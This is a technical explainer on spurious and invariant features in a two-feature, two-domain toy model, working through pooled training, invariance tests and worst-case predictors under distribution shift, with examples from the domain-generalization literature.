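# Spurious and invariant features in a two-domain toy model: why a less accurate feature can be the safer predictor

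## The two-domain model and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a feature is a property of the input. It is invariant if its relation to the correct answer stays the same across all sources of data, and spurious if that relation changes from one source to another. Ordinary training favors whatever predicts best on the data at hand, so a model can come to rely on a spurious feature instead of a slightly less accurate invariant one, and then make more errors when conditions change. Two features and two sources of data are enough to produce this effect, and a reader can work out every probability in such a small model by hand.

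The usual example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, that must tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Each photograph has a label, the correct answer ("cow" or "camel"), and many features, measurable properties that a prediction can use. The two relevant features here are the animal's shape and the background. Most photographed cows stand on green pasture and most photographed camels stand in deserts, so a classifier can do well using only the color of the ground, but it will then misjudge a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presented this as a thought experiment based on a real failure. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had shown the output of a commercial image-recognition service on pictures of cows. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow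 on a pasture, but its top five predictions for a cow at the seaside were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) later tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and found that even the best of them often relied on such correlations.

A domain is one source or condition of data with its own distribution, meaning the frequencies of labels, features and combinations of the two. Many papers call this an "environment". Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give the example of pictures from Ireland, where most cows appear on grass, and pictures from India, where many more appear on city streets. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Beery and colleagues measured the effect of one using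 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals set off. Their classifier mislabeled 19% of new images from the locations it had trained on and 41% of images from other locations in the same region. Pooled training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimization (ERM), merges the examples from all domains, ignores which domain each came from, and adjusts the model to minimize the average loss, where loss measures how bad a prediction is. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the cow problem, 80% of the cows in one domain and 90% in the other stand on green pasture. The difference between those figures is the evidence that the background is unstable, and pooled training discards it.

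### Two features, two domains

The toy model reduces the animal's shape and the background to one two-valued feature each. The label Y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equal probability. Feature A, the shape, is +1 if the animal looks like a cow and −1 if it looks like a camel. Feature S, the background, is +1 for pasture and −1 for desert. A feature is right on an example when its value equals Y, and its agreement rate in a domain is the probability that it is right.

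A has an agreement rate of 75% in both domains. S has an agreement rate of 100% in domain 1 and 60% in domain 2. The domains are equal in size. The animal's own shape is right only three times in four to reflect the noise in real features (bad light, awkward angles) and in real labels. Colored MNIST, a benchmark of tinted handwritten digits, has the same 75% rate because its designers deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels.

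For each example, a fair coin toss determines Y. A is a copy of Y with its sign reversed with probability 0.25. S is also a copy of Y, with its sign reversed with probability 0 in domain 1 and 0.4 in domain 2. The two reversals come from separate random draws, so A and S are independent given Y. Among cows, or among camels, knowing that the shape is right does not change the chance that the background is right. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a paper on using unstable features safely, calls features with this property complementary.

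Independence means that the probability of each combination is the product of the separate probabilities. In domain 2, for example, both features are right with probability 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, and only A is right with probability 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. Since the domains have equal size, each pooled figure is the plain average of the two domains' figures.

| Case | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
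| Both features right | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Only A right | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| Only S right | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Neither right | 0% | 10% | 5% |

Adding the first two rows gives the accuracy of a rule that predicts the value of A, which is 75% in every column. Adding the first and third rows gives the accuracy of a rule that predicts the value of S, which is 100% in domain 1, 60% in domain 2 and 80% on the pooled data. S is therefore five points more accurate than A on the pooled data, but the pooled figure doesn't show how much the accuracy of S differs between the two domains.

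The agreement rates determine this table only because we assume independence. Without that assumption, the background in domain 2 might be right only on pictures where the shape was also right. The rates would still be 75% and 60%, but the four cases would make up 60%, 15%, 0% and 25% of the pictures.

### Testing a feature for invariance

A feature is invariant when the probability of the label given the feature's value is the same in every domain considered. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* defines a "stable" feature this way, and *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) applies the same condition to sets of features.

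Half of all examples have Y = +1, and A equals +1 on 75% of those, or 37.5% of the total. The other half have Y = −1, and A equals +1 on 25% of those, or 12.5% of the total. So A equals +1 on 50% of examples, and the share of these with label +1 is 37.5/50 = 0.75. This calculation is the same in both domains, but the same steps for S give a different answer in each.

| Probability that Y = +1 | Domain 1 | Domain 2 |
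|---|---|---|
| given A = +1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| given S = +1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

By symmetry, when the feature is −1, the probability of a +1 label is 0.25 in both domains for A, but 0 in one domain and 0.4 in the other for S, so only A passes the test. Kamath and colleagues state the condition using the expected value of the label instead of its probability. For labels of +1 and −1, the expected value is twice the probability of +1, minus one. It is 0.5 in both domains when A = +1, but falls from 1.0 to 0.2 when S = +1. The two versions of the test always agree for a two-valued label.

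A feature can pass the test and still be useless. One that takes the same value on every photograph passes, because the probability of a cow is 0.5 in both domains, but it doesn't help predict which photographs show cows. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about a regression that uses no inputs. A is useful because it is both invariant and informative.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines invariant and spurious features by the reverse test, which is whether the probability of the feature, given the label, stays fixed. The two tests agree in the toy model because cows and camels are equally common in both domains, but they can give different results when the balance of labels changes. In a third domain where 90% of the animals were cows and A still matched the label 75% of the time for each animal, the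 probability of a cow given A = +1 would be 0.675/0.70, or about 0.96, up from 0.75. A would then pass the reverse test but fail the one used here. This problem doesn't arise for a feature that fully determines the label. In the formal cow-and-camel problem in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), the share of cows runs from 30% to 70% over three domains, but the probability of the label given the animal's features never changes because those features determine the label exactly.

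In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, whether or not it is stable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but it is steady enough to help predict the tide. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that 44% treated a correlation as spurious because it fails to generalize, while only 4% relied on a causal definition. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list "shortcuts" and "dataset biases" among the other names researchers have used for the problem.

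In the toy model, calling a feature "spurious" means only that its relation to the label changes between domains, regardless of what causes what. The three-step recipe makes both A and S as noisy copies of Y, but only A is invariant. One could also reverse the first two steps, drawing A first and then flipping it a quarter of the time to get Y. Every figure in the tables would stay the same, so the figures cannot show whether the shape produces the label or the label produces the shape.

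### Where the two features disagree

When A and S have the same value, any sensible rule predicts that value. The choice between A and S matters only when they differ, as with a cow-shaped animal in a desert.

In domain 1 the features disagree on 25% of examples, and S is right on every one. A classifier trained only there would gain nothing from using the shape. In domain 2 they disagree on 45% of examples, with A right on 30% and S on 15%, so A is right in two-thirds of the conflicts. The better feature to follow in a conflict therefore depends on the domain.

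A is invariant even though, in these conflicts, it goes from never being right in domain 1 to being right in two cases out of three in domain 2. The test of invariance conditions only on A, so it averages over the cases where S agrees with A and the cases where it does not. The probability of the label given both features changes between domains. If A and S are both +1, the label is +1 with certainty in domain 1 and with probability 45/55, or about 0.82, in domain 2. A predictor that uses S as well as A therefore has more information but loses the invariance that A had alone.

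On the pooled data, the features disagree on 35% of examples. S alone is right on 20% of examples and A alone on 15%, so when they disagree the odds are 4 to 3 in favor of S. This five-point difference equals the gap between their pooled accuracies, 80% and 75%, because examples where both features are right count equally toward each accuracy. The feature with the higher pooled accuracy is therefore always right in more of the pooled disagreements, whether or not the features are independent given the label.

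### The best predictor on the pooled data

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each label. Log loss, a common way to score these probabilities, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01, so log loss penalizes confident errors most. Average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies in the data. The best pooled predictor therefore outputs the pooled probability of Y = +1 for each combination of A and S.

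The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing both features:

odds(Y = +1 | A, S) = [P(Y = +1) / P(Y = −1)] × [P(A, S | Y = +1) / P(A, S | Y = −1)]

The first ratio is 1, because the labels are balanced. If A and S are independent given Y in the pooled data, the second ratio splits into a factor for A and a factor for S. When A = +1, the factor for A is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and when A = −1 it is 1/3. When S = +1, the factor for S is 0.80/0.20 = 4, and when S = −1 it is 1/4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

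log-odds(Y = +1 | A, S) = A log 3 + S log 4

With natural logarithms the weights are about 1.10 for A and 1.39 for S.

The independence still holds after the two domains are pooled, since both features are right on 60% of examples, which is exactly 0.75 × 0.80. Pooling can create a dependence that neither domain has alone, but it does not here because A's agreement rate is the same in both domains. If A agreed with the label 90% of the time in domain 1 and 60% in domain 2, its pooled rate would still be 75%, but both features would be right on 63% of pooled examples. Both would be more reliable in domain 1 than in domain 2, so on a pooled example where one is right, the other would be more likely to be right too, and adding the two separate weights would no longer give the exact answer.

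| A | S | Log-odds of Y = +1 | Probability of Y = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | log 12 ≈ 2.48 | 12/13 ≈ 92% |
| −1 | +1 | log (4/3) ≈ 0.29 | 4/7 ≈ 57% |
| +1 | −1 | −log (4/3) ≈ −0.29 | 3/7 ≈ 43% |
| −1 | −1 | −log 12 ≈ −2.48 | 1/13 ≈ 8% |

These figures match the table of cases. When the features agree, they are right on 60% of all examples and wrong on 5%, so the odds that they are right are 12 to 1. When they disagree, S is right on 20% of all examples and A on 15%, so the odds favor S by 4 to 3.

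The weights follow a general rule for combining independent votes. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) consider independent experts who vote +1 or −1 on a question whose two answers are equally likely. They credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with the result that the best decision gives an expert who is right with probability p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). Treating A and S as two such experts, with pooled accuracies of 75% and 80%, gives weights of log 3 and log 4. For unbalanced labels, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves a version that adds the log-odds from the two features and subtracts the log-odds of the label.

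With only two features, the one with the larger weight determines the label whenever they disagree. The pooled predictor therefore has the sign of S in all four rows and always chooses the same label as "predict S", with an accuracy of 100% in domain 1 and 60% in domain 2. A affects only the confidence, which falls from 92% to 57% when the shape contradicts the background, so it changes the log loss but not the accuracy.

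Squared loss, which penalizes the squared distance between the prediction and the label, gives the same result, so the choice of loss is not responsible for it. Minimizing squared loss makes the prediction equal to the expected value of Y for each combination of S and A. This value is about 0.85 when both features are +1 and about 0.14 when S = +1 and A = −1, according to formulas that Kamath and colleagues derive. The prediction again has the same sign as S.

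The pooled weight of log 4 for S does not match the weight that either domain would give alone. Training only on domain 2 would give S a weight of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, while A would keep its weight of log 3, about 1.10, so the predictor would follow A whenever the two features disagree. In domain 1, S is always correct, so its odds are 1 to 0 and its weight has no finite value, because training can always lower the log loss further by increasing that weight.

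S receives zero weight only if its errors in one domain cancel its successes in the other. For example, with agreement rates of 60% and 40%, the pooled rate is 50% and the weight is log 1, which is zero. Research on regression with many features has found the same pattern. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) proves that an analysis of pooled data will tend to include spurious predictors under certain conditions, the first being that their effects do not average out to zero across domains. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) also concludes that merging data from distinct domains is not enough to remove the bias that spurious features introduce.

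### The two-bit notation

If the agreement rates are treated as parameters, the example becomes the "two-bit" model, which Kamath and colleagues devised as an abstract version of Colored MNIST. Each domain has two agreement rates, one for each feature, and the label is balanced in every domain. Similar models with more features exist, including a four-feature example in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* by Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021).

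Kamath and colleagues write a domain as a pair (α, β), where α is the probability that the first feature differs from the label and β is the probability that the second one does. These are flip rates, and an agreement rate is one minus a flip rate. Domain 1 of the toy model is (0.25, 0) and domain 2 is (0.25, 0.4). Holding α fixed and varying β between 0 and 1 gives a family of domains in which the first feature is invariant and the second is not. Domain 1 is at the edge of that family, where β = 0, which is why the weight of S has no finite value there.

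*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* generates nearly the same data, with a stable feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time. However, its parameters are rates of agreement with the label, while Kamath and colleagues use rates of disagreement. A value of 0.1 for the unstable feature therefore means 90% agreement in Kamath and colleagues' notation but 10% agreement here.

With this notation, we can also state exactly what pooling loses. When α is the same in two domains of equal size, the merged data have the same distribution as a single domain whose β is the average of the two. Pooling (0.25, 0) with (0.25, 0.4) gives (0.25, 0.2), a single domain in which the background agrees with the label 80% of the time. No analysis of the pooled examples, however many there are, can distinguish this mixture from data in which the background agrees with the label 80% of the time in every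 domain. Researchers often unintentionally discard the record of which domain each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues cite the NIST collection of handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of the MNIST data set took examples from this collection and shuffled them so that the training and test data would contain similar mixes of writers, which removed the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

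## Why the less accurate feature is the safer choice

Pooled training on the two domains gives a predictor that always picks the label S indicates. To see how well it does on new data, consider a third domain where cows and camels are again equally common, A still agrees with the label 75% of the time, and S agrees with it at some rate s, independently of A given the label. We are assuming that A keeps its rate, which two training domains can only partly support. A rule that follows A is then right on 75% of the new examples, and a rule that follows S is right on a share s of them, so following S is more accurate only when s is above 0.75.

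At s = 0.5 the background is no better than a coin toss, because cows and camels each stand on pasture half the time. At s = 0.2 most cows are in the desert and most camels are on pasture, so following the background gives the wrong animal four times in five. In that domain, A is right and S is wrong on 60% of pictures, and S is right and A is wrong on 5%. The features therefore disagree on 65% of pictures, and A is right in 12 of every 13 disagreements.

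| Agreement rate s | Follow A | Follow S | Conflicts in which A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (domain 1) | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.6 (domain 2) | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 20% | 92% |

Switching from A to S can raise accuracy by at most 25 points, when s = 1, but can lower it by as much as 75 points, when s = 0.

Trained classifiers can decline in the same way. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether readers had found a product review helpful. They arranged the training data so that a review's sentiment (positive or negative) agreed with its label (helpful or unhelpful) only 30% of the time, then tested the model on data with other agreement rates. The model had learned to use the reversed correlation, so its accuracy fell steeply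 as the rate rose, and at 80% it did worse than chance. Versions trained with a suitable penalty for depending on sentiment did better in the new domains and somewhat worse on data like the training data.

### The best rule for the worst case

Following A gives the highest possible worst-case accuracy over any set of such domains that includes s = 0.5. Statisticians call such a rule minimax because it minimizes the maximum error.

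1. At s = 0.5, a fair coin toss decides whether S equals the label. S is then independent of both the label and A, so the probability of the label given A and S is the same as its probability given A alone.
2. For each combination of A and S, the likelier label is the one A indicates, and it is right 75% of the time. No rule can therefore exceed 75% in this domain. Choosing at random between rules doesn't help, because it only averages their accuracies.
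3. The worst-case accuracy of a rule is never higher than its accuracy in any single domain of the set. Every rule therefore has a worst-case accuracy of 75% or less.
4. Following A gives 75% in every domain, so it reaches this ceiling.

At s = 0.5, no other rule matches the 75% accuracy of following A. Each of the four combinations of A and S makes up a quarter of the examples. On each combination where a rule departs from A, it is right 25% of the time instead of 75%, which lowers its overall accuracy by 12.5 points. For example, a rule that answers "cow" if either feature points to a cow has an accuracy of 62.5%.

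The set doesn't need to contain s = 0.5 exactly. For any fixed rule, accuracy is a linear function of s, so accuracy at 0.5 is the average of the accuracies at 0.4 and 0.6. No rule can beat 75% at 0.5, so every rule must score 75% or lower at 0.4 or 0.6. For accuracy, domain 2 alone is enough. The best predictor for domain 2 follows A whenever A and S conflict, so no rule can beat 75% there. Following A is therefore the best worst-case rule over the two training domains, with a lowest accuracy of 75%, compared with 60% for following S. The condition s = 0.5 matters more for predictors that output probabilities, because a background that is right 60% of the time can improve a probability without changing the chosen label.

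In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a general theorem with the same structure. They consider all domains that share one conditional distribution of the label given a chosen set of features. The best predictor based on that set is minimax over these domains, even against predictors that use every feature. The domains include some in which the remaining features are pure noise, as S is at s = 0.5.

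Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, make that requirement explicit and extend the result to classification with log loss. One of their sufficient conditions is that every possible domain has a counterpart with the same distribution of stable features, in which the unstable features add no information about the label. They also give an example where the requirement fails. The label is a fair coin toss, and one feature, X1, copies it either perfectly or with a small probability p of error, depending on a second feature whose behavior can change freely between domains. No informative set of features is invariant, so the invariant predictor always outputs a probability of one half, with an average squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both features has an error of at most p(1 − p) in every domain, which is 0.09 when p = 0.1. The invariant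 predictor does worse because it ignores X1, which is informative in every domain even though its relationship to the label changes.

### The cost of confident errors

Under log loss, the best predictor that uses only A assigns probability 0.75 to the label A indicates. Its average loss is 0.75 × 0.29 + 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.56 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). A predictor that assigns each animal probability one half has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The worst-case proof also holds for log loss, since no predictor can do better than 0.56 at s = 0.5 and the best A-only predictor has a loss of 0.56 at every s.

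The pooled predictor, with weights log 3 for A and log 4 for S, has a different loss in each of the four cases.

| Case | Probability given to the true label | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both features right | 12/13 | 0.08 |
| Only S right | 4/7 | 0.56 |
| Only A right | 3/7 | 0.85 |
| Neither right | 1/13 | 2.56 |

A is right three times in four whatever S does. The average loss is therefore 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.20 when S is right and 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 2.56 = 1.28 when S is wrong. In a domain with agreement rate s, the pooled predictor has an expected loss of

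L(s) = 0.20s + 1.28(1 − s)

On the pooled training data, where s averages 0.8, the predictor that uses both features has a loss of about 0.42, compared with 0.56 for A alone. At s = 0.2, its loss is about 1.06, which is worse than the 0.69 from a coin flip, while the loss for A alone stays at 0.56. Almost half of the 1.06 comes from pictures on which both features are wrong. These pictures make up 5% of the training data but 20% of the new domain, and the predictor assigns 92% probability to the wrong animal on each of them.

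The pooled predictor does worse than A alone whenever s is below about 0.66, and worse than a coin flip whenever s is below about 0.54. In domain 2, one of the two training domains, s is already below 0.66, so A alone would do better there than the pooled predictor, which has a loss of 0.63. This is hard to see in the average loss because the pooled predictor's loss in domain 1 is only 0.20.

The result is similar under squared loss. Kamath and colleagues trained a predictor on pooled data from two domains, where the unstable feature agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time, and tested it where the two agreed 10% of the time. Its loss was 0.985, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero and 0.375 for the invariant predictor.

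The formula for L(s) also separates the two causes of the increase in loss. When the agreement rate s falls, the loss rises by 1.08 times the drop, where 1.08 is the difference between the loss when S is wrong and the loss when S is right. The size of the drop depends on the new domain, but the multiplier depends only on the predictor, and it is zero for a predictor that uses A alone. *GRIT* (2025), a paper on robustness to distribution shift, derives a similar bound for predictors with many features, which separates the size of the shift in the unstable features from the size of the predictor's weights on them. Training can reduce those weights without knowledge of the new domain.

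### Average performance

Following S is the better choice for someone who will use the classifier in many new domains, each equally likely to resemble domain 1 or domain 2, and who cares only about the total number of errors, not the worst case. S then has an expected accuracy of 80%, against 75% for A. More generally, if a new domain resembles domain 1 with probability p and domain 2 otherwise, following S has an expected accuracy of p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.4p, which is higher than 75% when p is above 0.375.

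Accuracy is linear in s, so this comparison depends only on the mean of s. If s is equally likely to take any value from 0.6 to 1, its mean is 0.8 and S is more accurate on average. If any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the mean is 0.5 and A is more accurate by an average of 25 percentage points.

In regression, the spread of the domains matters as well as their mean. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyze a model in which an unstable feature equals the target times a coefficient, plus noise, and each domain draws its own coefficient at random. When the coefficients average zero, the invariant predictor's expected squared error in a new domain is no higher than that of pooled regression. When they average some other value, the invariant predictor still has a lower expected error if their variance is large enough. This differs from the toy model because the errors are squared. A domain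 with an extreme coefficient can produce an error of any size, and a domain with the opposite deviation doesn't offset it. In the toy model, s stays between 0 and 1, and the loss changes linearly with it.

A predictor can also be chosen by a standard between average and worst-case performance. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that predictors chosen for average performance can fail badly in many domains, while those chosen for the worst case tend to be too conservative because the worst case is unlikely in practice. They propose choosing the predictor with the lowest error limit that holds in a fraction α of domains. Suppose that s is 0.9 in 95% of future domains and 0.2 in the other 5%. Following S gives an error of 10% in the common domains and 80% in the rare ones, while following A always gives 25%. With α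 = 0.9, the rare domains don't affect the choice, and the criterion selects S. With α = 0.99 they do, and it selects A. Setting α = 1 gives the worst-case standard. However, estimating such a fraction precisely takes data from many domains, and the toy model has only two.

The worst case matters more when people can react to the predictor. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that sets car premiums using the number of safety features, which affects the chance of a claim, and the car's color, which is only correlated with it. A customer who learns this can choose another color and pay less without becoming less likely to make a claim. Using color as a predictor then causes the distribution shift, so past frequencies are a poor guide to how often the shift will happen.

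Kühne and colleagues tested this on a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which sensors measure a controllable light source. An opponent could choose among up to 49 experimental settings to lower a predictor's average output. The opponent succeeded only against the predictor that used every variable. When many settings were available, that predictor also had the highest error of those compared.

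### When the shift has a limit

The worst-case proof requires that s can equal 0.5 or fall on both sides of it. If s can instead only range from 0.6 to 1, perhaps because cows always need some grass, the best worst-case predictor under log loss uses both features. It keeps the weight log 3 for A and gives S the weight log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which is the optimal weight for S in domain 2.

For any fixed predictor, expected log loss is linear in s, because it equals s times the average loss when S is right plus (1 − s) times the average loss when S is wrong. The proposed predictor has a positive weight on S, so whether A is right or wrong, it gives the true label a higher probability when S is right than when S is wrong. Its expected loss therefore decreases as s rises and is highest at s = 0.6, the lowest allowed value.

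Let q be this predictor and r be any other predictor. The highest loss of r over the range is at least its loss at s = 0.6, which is at least the loss of q there, because q is the optimal predictor for that domain. The loss of q at s = 0.6 is also its highest loss over the range, so no predictor has a lower worst-case loss than q.

| Predictor | s = 1 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
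| A alone | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Pooled, S weight log 4 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Bounded, S weight log 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The worst-case loss falls only slightly, from 0.562 to 0.547, but the loss at s = 1 falls from 0.56 to 0.43. The bounded predictor also follows A whenever A and S conflict, so its accuracy is 75% in every domain and S affects only its confidence. If the assumed limit is wrong, the damage is modest. The bounded predictor has a higher loss than A alone when s is below about 0.55, but even at s = 0.2 its loss is slightly lower than that of a coin flip.

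The same proof works for any lower limit b on s between 0.5 and 1, with log(b/(1 − b)) as the weight of S. At b = 0.5 the weight is zero, so the predictor again uses only A. At b = 0.8 the weight is log 4, the same as in pooled training. Pooled training therefore gives the best worst-case predictor if s never falls below 0.8, but s is already 0.6 in one of the training domains.

Minimizing the larger of the two training losses would give the bounded predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the training losses. In the toy model, all the weight falls on domain 2. The resulting predictor protects against mixtures of the training domains but not against a domain where s is lower than in either of them.

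The chain of inequalities in the proof is an instance of a general principle. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that, under broad conditions, the prediction with the lowest worst-case log loss is the optimal prediction for the distribution with the highest entropy, the one whose outcomes are hardest to predict. In the bounded problem, the hardest domain is the one with s = 0.6. When s can range from 0 to 1, the hardest is s = 0.5. Grünwald and Dawid also warn that every minimax approach has its own problems. The main one here is that the answer depends entirely on which domains we count as possible.

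Regression has a similar middle ground. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, note that a model based only on causes has the best worst-case error when other variables can change by any amount, but that changes in practice are seldom that large. Their method penalizes errors that vary with the source of the data, and stronger penalties guard against larger shifts. At one setting it reproduces ordinary regression, and as the penalty grows it approaches the causal model, if the sources affect the target only through the predictors. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) describes a related method that assumes no uncertainty about variables whose predictions are the same in every observed domain. For the others, the assumed uncertainty grows in proportion to a tuning parameter.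 In the toy model, the lower limit on s has the same function, since lowering it reduces the weight of S without changing the weight of A.

### Why a feature would be stable

So far the stability of A has been an assumption. One reason to expect stability is that a feature causes the label. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a regression in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2:

X1 = noise with variance σ²

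Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped) with mean zero, and σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The task is to predict Y by least squares, which finds the coefficients with the lowest average squared error. With both features available, the best prediction is a weighted average of X1 and X2, where each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of that feature's error as an estimate of Y. The error variance is σ² for X1 and 1 for X2, so the coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) for X1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X2.

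| Features used | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Squared error | Coefficients at σ² = 20 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| X2 alone | 0.952 | 0.95 | 0.976 | 0.98 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.91 | 0.048, 0.952 | 0.95 |

In both domains, X2 predicts Y with an error 10 to 20 times smaller than X1 does, but only the regression on X1 has the same coefficient in both. Arjovsky and colleagues then allow new domains that replace the equation for X2 with anything, such as a constant value of one million. A predictor with a coefficient of 0.9 on X2 would miss Y by roughly 900,000 in that domain. Since X2 can be arbitrarily large, any predictor that gives it a nonzero coefficient has an unlimited worst-case error. Predicting Y = X1 gives an error equal to the variance of the noise in Y, which they assume stays within a finite range.

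The coefficient of X2 depends on how widely Y varies relative to the noise in X2. Y varies more in the second training domain, so the coefficient changes even though the equation for X2 stays the same. The coefficient of X1 comes directly from the equation that produces Y. Changes in the distribution of X1, or in how Y produces X2, do not affect that equation. Predicting Y from its causes is therefore stable as long as the process that produces Y does not change.

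Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed this reasoning and used stability to search for causes. They prove that, in linear models, the direct causes of a target give an invariant prediction if the domains differ only through changes to variables other than the target. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the features. It keeps a subset if a statistical test does not reject the hypothesis that the regression on it has the same coefficients and error distribution in every domain. It then reports only the features that appear in all the subsets it kept. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% probability that every reported feature is a true cause.

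The method would reject even X1 in the example above, because the error variance rises from 10 to 20. Suppose instead that the noise in Y always has variance 10 and only the variance of X1 changes, from 10 to 20. With enough data, the four subsets then give these results:

- The empty set fails, because the variance of Y rises from 20 to 30.
- X2 alone fails, because its coefficient rises from 0.952 to 0.968.
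- X1 alone passes, with a coefficient of 1 and an error variance of 10 in both domains.
- X1 and X2 together also pass, with coefficients of 0.091 and 0.909 and an error variance of 0.91 in both domains.

Only X1 belongs to both of the subsets that passed, so the method correctly reports it as the cause. For prediction, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use a similar test but then select the passing subset with the lowest prediction error, which here is X1 and X2 together. The pair's error is 11 times smaller than that of X1 alone, and the pair remains a good choice as long as Y keeps producing X2 in the same way. If the next domain changes that process, the prediction can fail badly. The training data cannot rule out such a change, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues say that some untestable assumption about the new domain is unavoidable.

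### Stable features that are not causes

In the two-bit model the label produces both features, so A is stable without causing anything.

Invariant causal prediction gives a sensible answer here if we test whether the probability of the label given the chosen features is the same in both domains. A passes, but S fails, both alone and together with A. The empty set also passes, because half the animals in each domain are cows. No feature belongs to both passing subsets, so the method identifies no cause. If we instead choose the most predictive passing subset, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues do, we get A.

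In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) argues that any learning algorithm with guaranteed performance across domains must encode causal structure. One step of the proof assumes that a feature whose relation to the label never changes must be a cause, and A is a counterexample. The theorem also states that any predictor using spurious features has a higher worst-case loss than the causal predictor, which is false when the shift is bounded. If we generate the same data by drawing A first and producing the label from it, A is a cause, but the bounded predictor, which also uses S, still has the lower worst-case loss for s between 0.6 and 1.

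Arjovsky and colleagues also conclude that the predictor with the lowest worst-case error uses only the direct causes of the label, but they allow new domains to change the equation of every variable except the label. A domain could then change how the label produces A, and A would no longer be safe. Kühne and colleagues allow changes only to specified variables. Their recommended set, the "stable blanket", contains the causes of the label, the effects of the label that the changes cannot affect, and the other causes of those effects. They prove that, in every allowed domain, the best predictor based on this set is at least as accurate as the best predictor based on the causes alone. In the toy model, A belongs to this set because only the process that produces S can change.

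Veitch and colleagues study text written to express a label, such as a film review written to explain a star rating, where the label again comes before the features. They show that a predictor that ignores a spurious attribute can be minimax if the attribute's link to the label is purely spurious and no value of the attribute completely determines the label. If the link is not purely spurious, the result can fail, because a part of the text that depends on both the label and the attribute may be useful in every domain, and a predictor that ignores the attribute has to discard it.

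Their result, like the toy model, assumes that the balance of labels stays fixed. The direction of cause and effect matters most for A when that balance changes. If A produces the label, an increase in cow-shaped animals leaves the probability of a cow given A = +1 unchanged. If the label produces A, an increase in cows raises that probability, as in the earlier example where 90% of the animals were cows. Following A is right 75% of the time after either change, but in that example always answering "cow" would be right 90% of the time.

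## Why ordinary training takes the spurious feature

S is more accurate than A on the pooled data partly because the two domains are equally large. If domain 2 instead supplied a share w of the examples, S would match the label on all of the domain 1 examples and 60% of the domain 2 examples, for a pooled accuracy of 1 − 0.4w. A's accuracy would stay at 75%, so A would be more accurate than S only if domain 2 supplied more than 62.5% of the data.

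| Share from domain 2 | Pooled accuracy of S | Log-odds weight of S | Odds that S is right in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | no finite value | always right |
| 1% | 99.6% | 5.52 | 83 to 1 |
| 10% | 96% | 3.18 | 8 to 1 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 3 |
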